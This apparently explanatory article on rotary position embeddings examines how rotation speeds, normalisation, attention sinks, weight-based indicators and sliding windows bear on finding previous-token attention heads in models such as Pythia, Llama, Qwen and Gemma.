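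Rotation speeds are easy to miscalculate for models that rotate only part of each head. Pythia 410M rotates only 16 of the 64 coordinates in each head, and its speeds depend on the 16. Its second pair turns at 0.32 radians per token, whereas a calculation with all 64 coordinates would give 0.75.

Llama 3.1 modifies the standard speeds to handle longer texts. The rule compares each pair's period with the original context of 8,192 tokens:

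- Pairs with periods under 2,048 tokens (pairs 1 to 29) keep their speeds.
- Pairs with periods over 8,192 tokens (pairs 36 to 64) turn eight times more slowly.
- Pairs 30 to 35 slow down by intermediate amounts.

This rescaling doesn't affect the fast pairs in a previous-token head, but it changes any calculation about slow ones. Llama 3.1's long slow pairs start at about pair 41. By the standard formula, that pair turns faster than Jonasson's limit for 128,000 tokens, which is 0.000049 radians per token, but its rescaled speed is 0.000034. The rescaling therefore explains the apparent mismatch, so there is no need to suppose that the bands are left over from training on shorter texts.

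Newer models such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3 also normalise each head's query and key before rotating them. They divide each vector by its root mean square and multiply each coordinate by a learned factor. If every factor were 1, a head with 128 coordinates could never have a logit above √128, or about 11.3. Even if the query and key were concentrated entirely in the fastest pair, the previous token's logit would be only 5.2 higher than its neighbours', so a head that attends almost exclusively to the previous token needs larger factors.

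Normalisation also complicates interventions. Setting some coordinates to zero before normalisation would enlarge all the others. Leaving a pair unrotated avoids this, because rotation comes after normalisation. Since the division depends on the whole vector, the logit can no longer be computed from fixed weight matrices alone, even when the offset is known.

Attention sinks can make a sharp head look weak. If a head puts 0.60 of its weight on BOS and 0.35 on the previous token, the previous token gets 88 per cent of the weight not on BOS. Recording both figures helps, because the share on BOS may indicate that the head works only in some contexts. Sinks can also distort the angle check if the averages include BOS, whose key often differs greatly from those of ordinary tokens.

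### Reading position from the weights alone

Running a model on random tokens takes little time, but an indicator based only on the weights would be faster and wouldn't depend on the test text. Chen and Yan proposed an early one in *What Rotary Position Embedding Can Tell Us* (2024). For each pair of coordinates, they measure the angle between the two corresponding rows of the query weights, and separately do the same for the key weights.

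If the two rows are parallel, every token's query part lies along the same line, because both coordinates are fixed multiples of one number. If the same holds for the keys, the phase hardly depends on the tokens, and the pair favours a fixed offset. If the rows are at right angles, the query part can point in any direction. Chen and Yan therefore link parallel rows to position and basic syntax, and rows at right angles to meaning.

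Parallel weight rows restrict a pair's query or key to a line, but it can still point either way along that line, and reversing either one turns the pair's peak into a trough. The direction is fixed only if nearly all tokens have the same sign along the relevant input direction. This happens in the first layers of Gemma and Llama, where the embeddings share a large component. That component can also fix the direction when the rows aren't parallel, as can Qwen2.5's large biases, which are separate from the weight rows. The indicator can therefore miss positional pairs as well as wrongly flag others.

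Chen and Yan measured the cosine of the angle between rows, ignoring its sign. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B Chat, the heads' averages ranged from 0.24 to 0.54. Even 0.24 is about 20 times what random rows would give. On short questions, the head with the highest average attended mainly to articles, prepositions and special tokens, while the head with the lowest attended to all the words of a phrase. A previous-token head would attend to each word in turn, whatever its type, so the attention plots don't show that the indicator finds such heads.

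Its averages by layer are more suggestive. In every model tested, including Llama 3 8B, they fall sharply after about three layers and rise slightly in the last layer. Gemma 7B uses its fast pairs in a similar pattern, most clearly in the first and last layers. But Llama's layer 15 head would be easy to miss in an average over its whole layer.

Chen and Yan also found that fine-tuning mostly changes rows that are nearly at right angles. They froze the other query rows in Llama 2 7B and lost no accuracy. Their strictest setting froze the 92 per cent of pairs with a cosine above 0.001. About 95 per cent of random pairs would exceed that threshold, so the result is weak evidence about whether the frozen rows were positional.

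Li Hengyu's later indicator measures how much of the total size of M's eigenvalues comes from their imaginary parts. Eigenvalues describe how a matrix stretches and rotates vectors, and their imaginary parts reflect the rotation. In Llama 3 8B, the five strongest previous-token heads have a median rank at the 79th percentile on this indicator. The median is at the 89th and 85th percentiles in the two Pythia models, but between the 14th and 26th in four models without RoPE.

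The indicator differs clearly between kinds of model, but it is a weak way to find individual heads. An investigator would have to keep about 215 of Llama's 1,024 heads to include three of the five strongest. The indicator fails completely in the small models with a symmetric M, because a symmetric matrix has no imaginary eigenvalues.

Li Hengyu tracked a related measure, based directly on the sine terms, through the training of Pythia 410M and a smaller Pythia model. Between steps 512 and 1,000, the eventual previous-token head's attention weight on offset 1 rose from 0.37 to 0.95, and its rank on the measure rose from the bottom 4 per cent to the top 10 per cent. The two rose together, so the head could not be identified in advance from the model's weights.

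### Position without fast rotation

A head can attend to the previous token without using its own fast pairs if its input already contains positional information. The causal mask is one source of this information. If a head without rotation gives equal weight to every visible token, and only BOS has a certain component in its value, then the output at position i contains 1/i of that component, which identifies the position. Barbero and colleagues note that earlier work proved models can recover absolute position from the mask, but doubt that the proof reflects what models can learn in practice.

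This signal is too coarse to pick out the previous token in a long text. The values for positions 8 and 9 are 0.125 and 0.111, but those for positions 998 and 999 differ by only about one millionth.

If earlier layers turn such signals into a more precise position, a later head can find the previous token by ordinary matching. One suitable logit is

λ·[2(i − 1)·j − j²]

This score is highest at j = i − 1, where it exceeds the score at either neighbouring position by λ. The query needs to contain i − 1, and the key needs to contain j and j². Slow or unrotated pairs could encode these values. A search for fast pairs would miss a head that works this way, but the ranking on random tokens would find it. Removing the rotation from the head's fast pairs would leave its attention pattern intact.

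Sliding windows supply another positional signal. In the first version of Mistral 7B, a token can attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens in each layer. The window's edge marks an exact distance, but one thousands of tokens beyond offset 1. The window has a more immediate effect on attention sinks, because once the text outgrows it, later tokens can no longer attend to BOS, and the weight that went there may move to the previous token or elsewhere. A head's scores may therefore differ between texts shorter and longer than the window, even though its rotation hasn't changed.

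A search by rotation speed can't cover every layer of Llama 4, because every fourth layer has no rotation. Urrutia and colleagues describe work by Yang and colleagues (2025), who also alternated layers with and without RoPE and got better answers to questions about long texts.

If a head in an unrotated layer attends to the previous token whatever the words are, it must be using information from earlier layers. An investigator could test whether the pattern depends on earlier previous-token heads by not rotating the fast pairs in those heads and seeing whether it disappears. In Llama 4's rotating layers, attention stays within chunks of 8,192 tokens, so the first token of each new chunk can't attend to the token before it.
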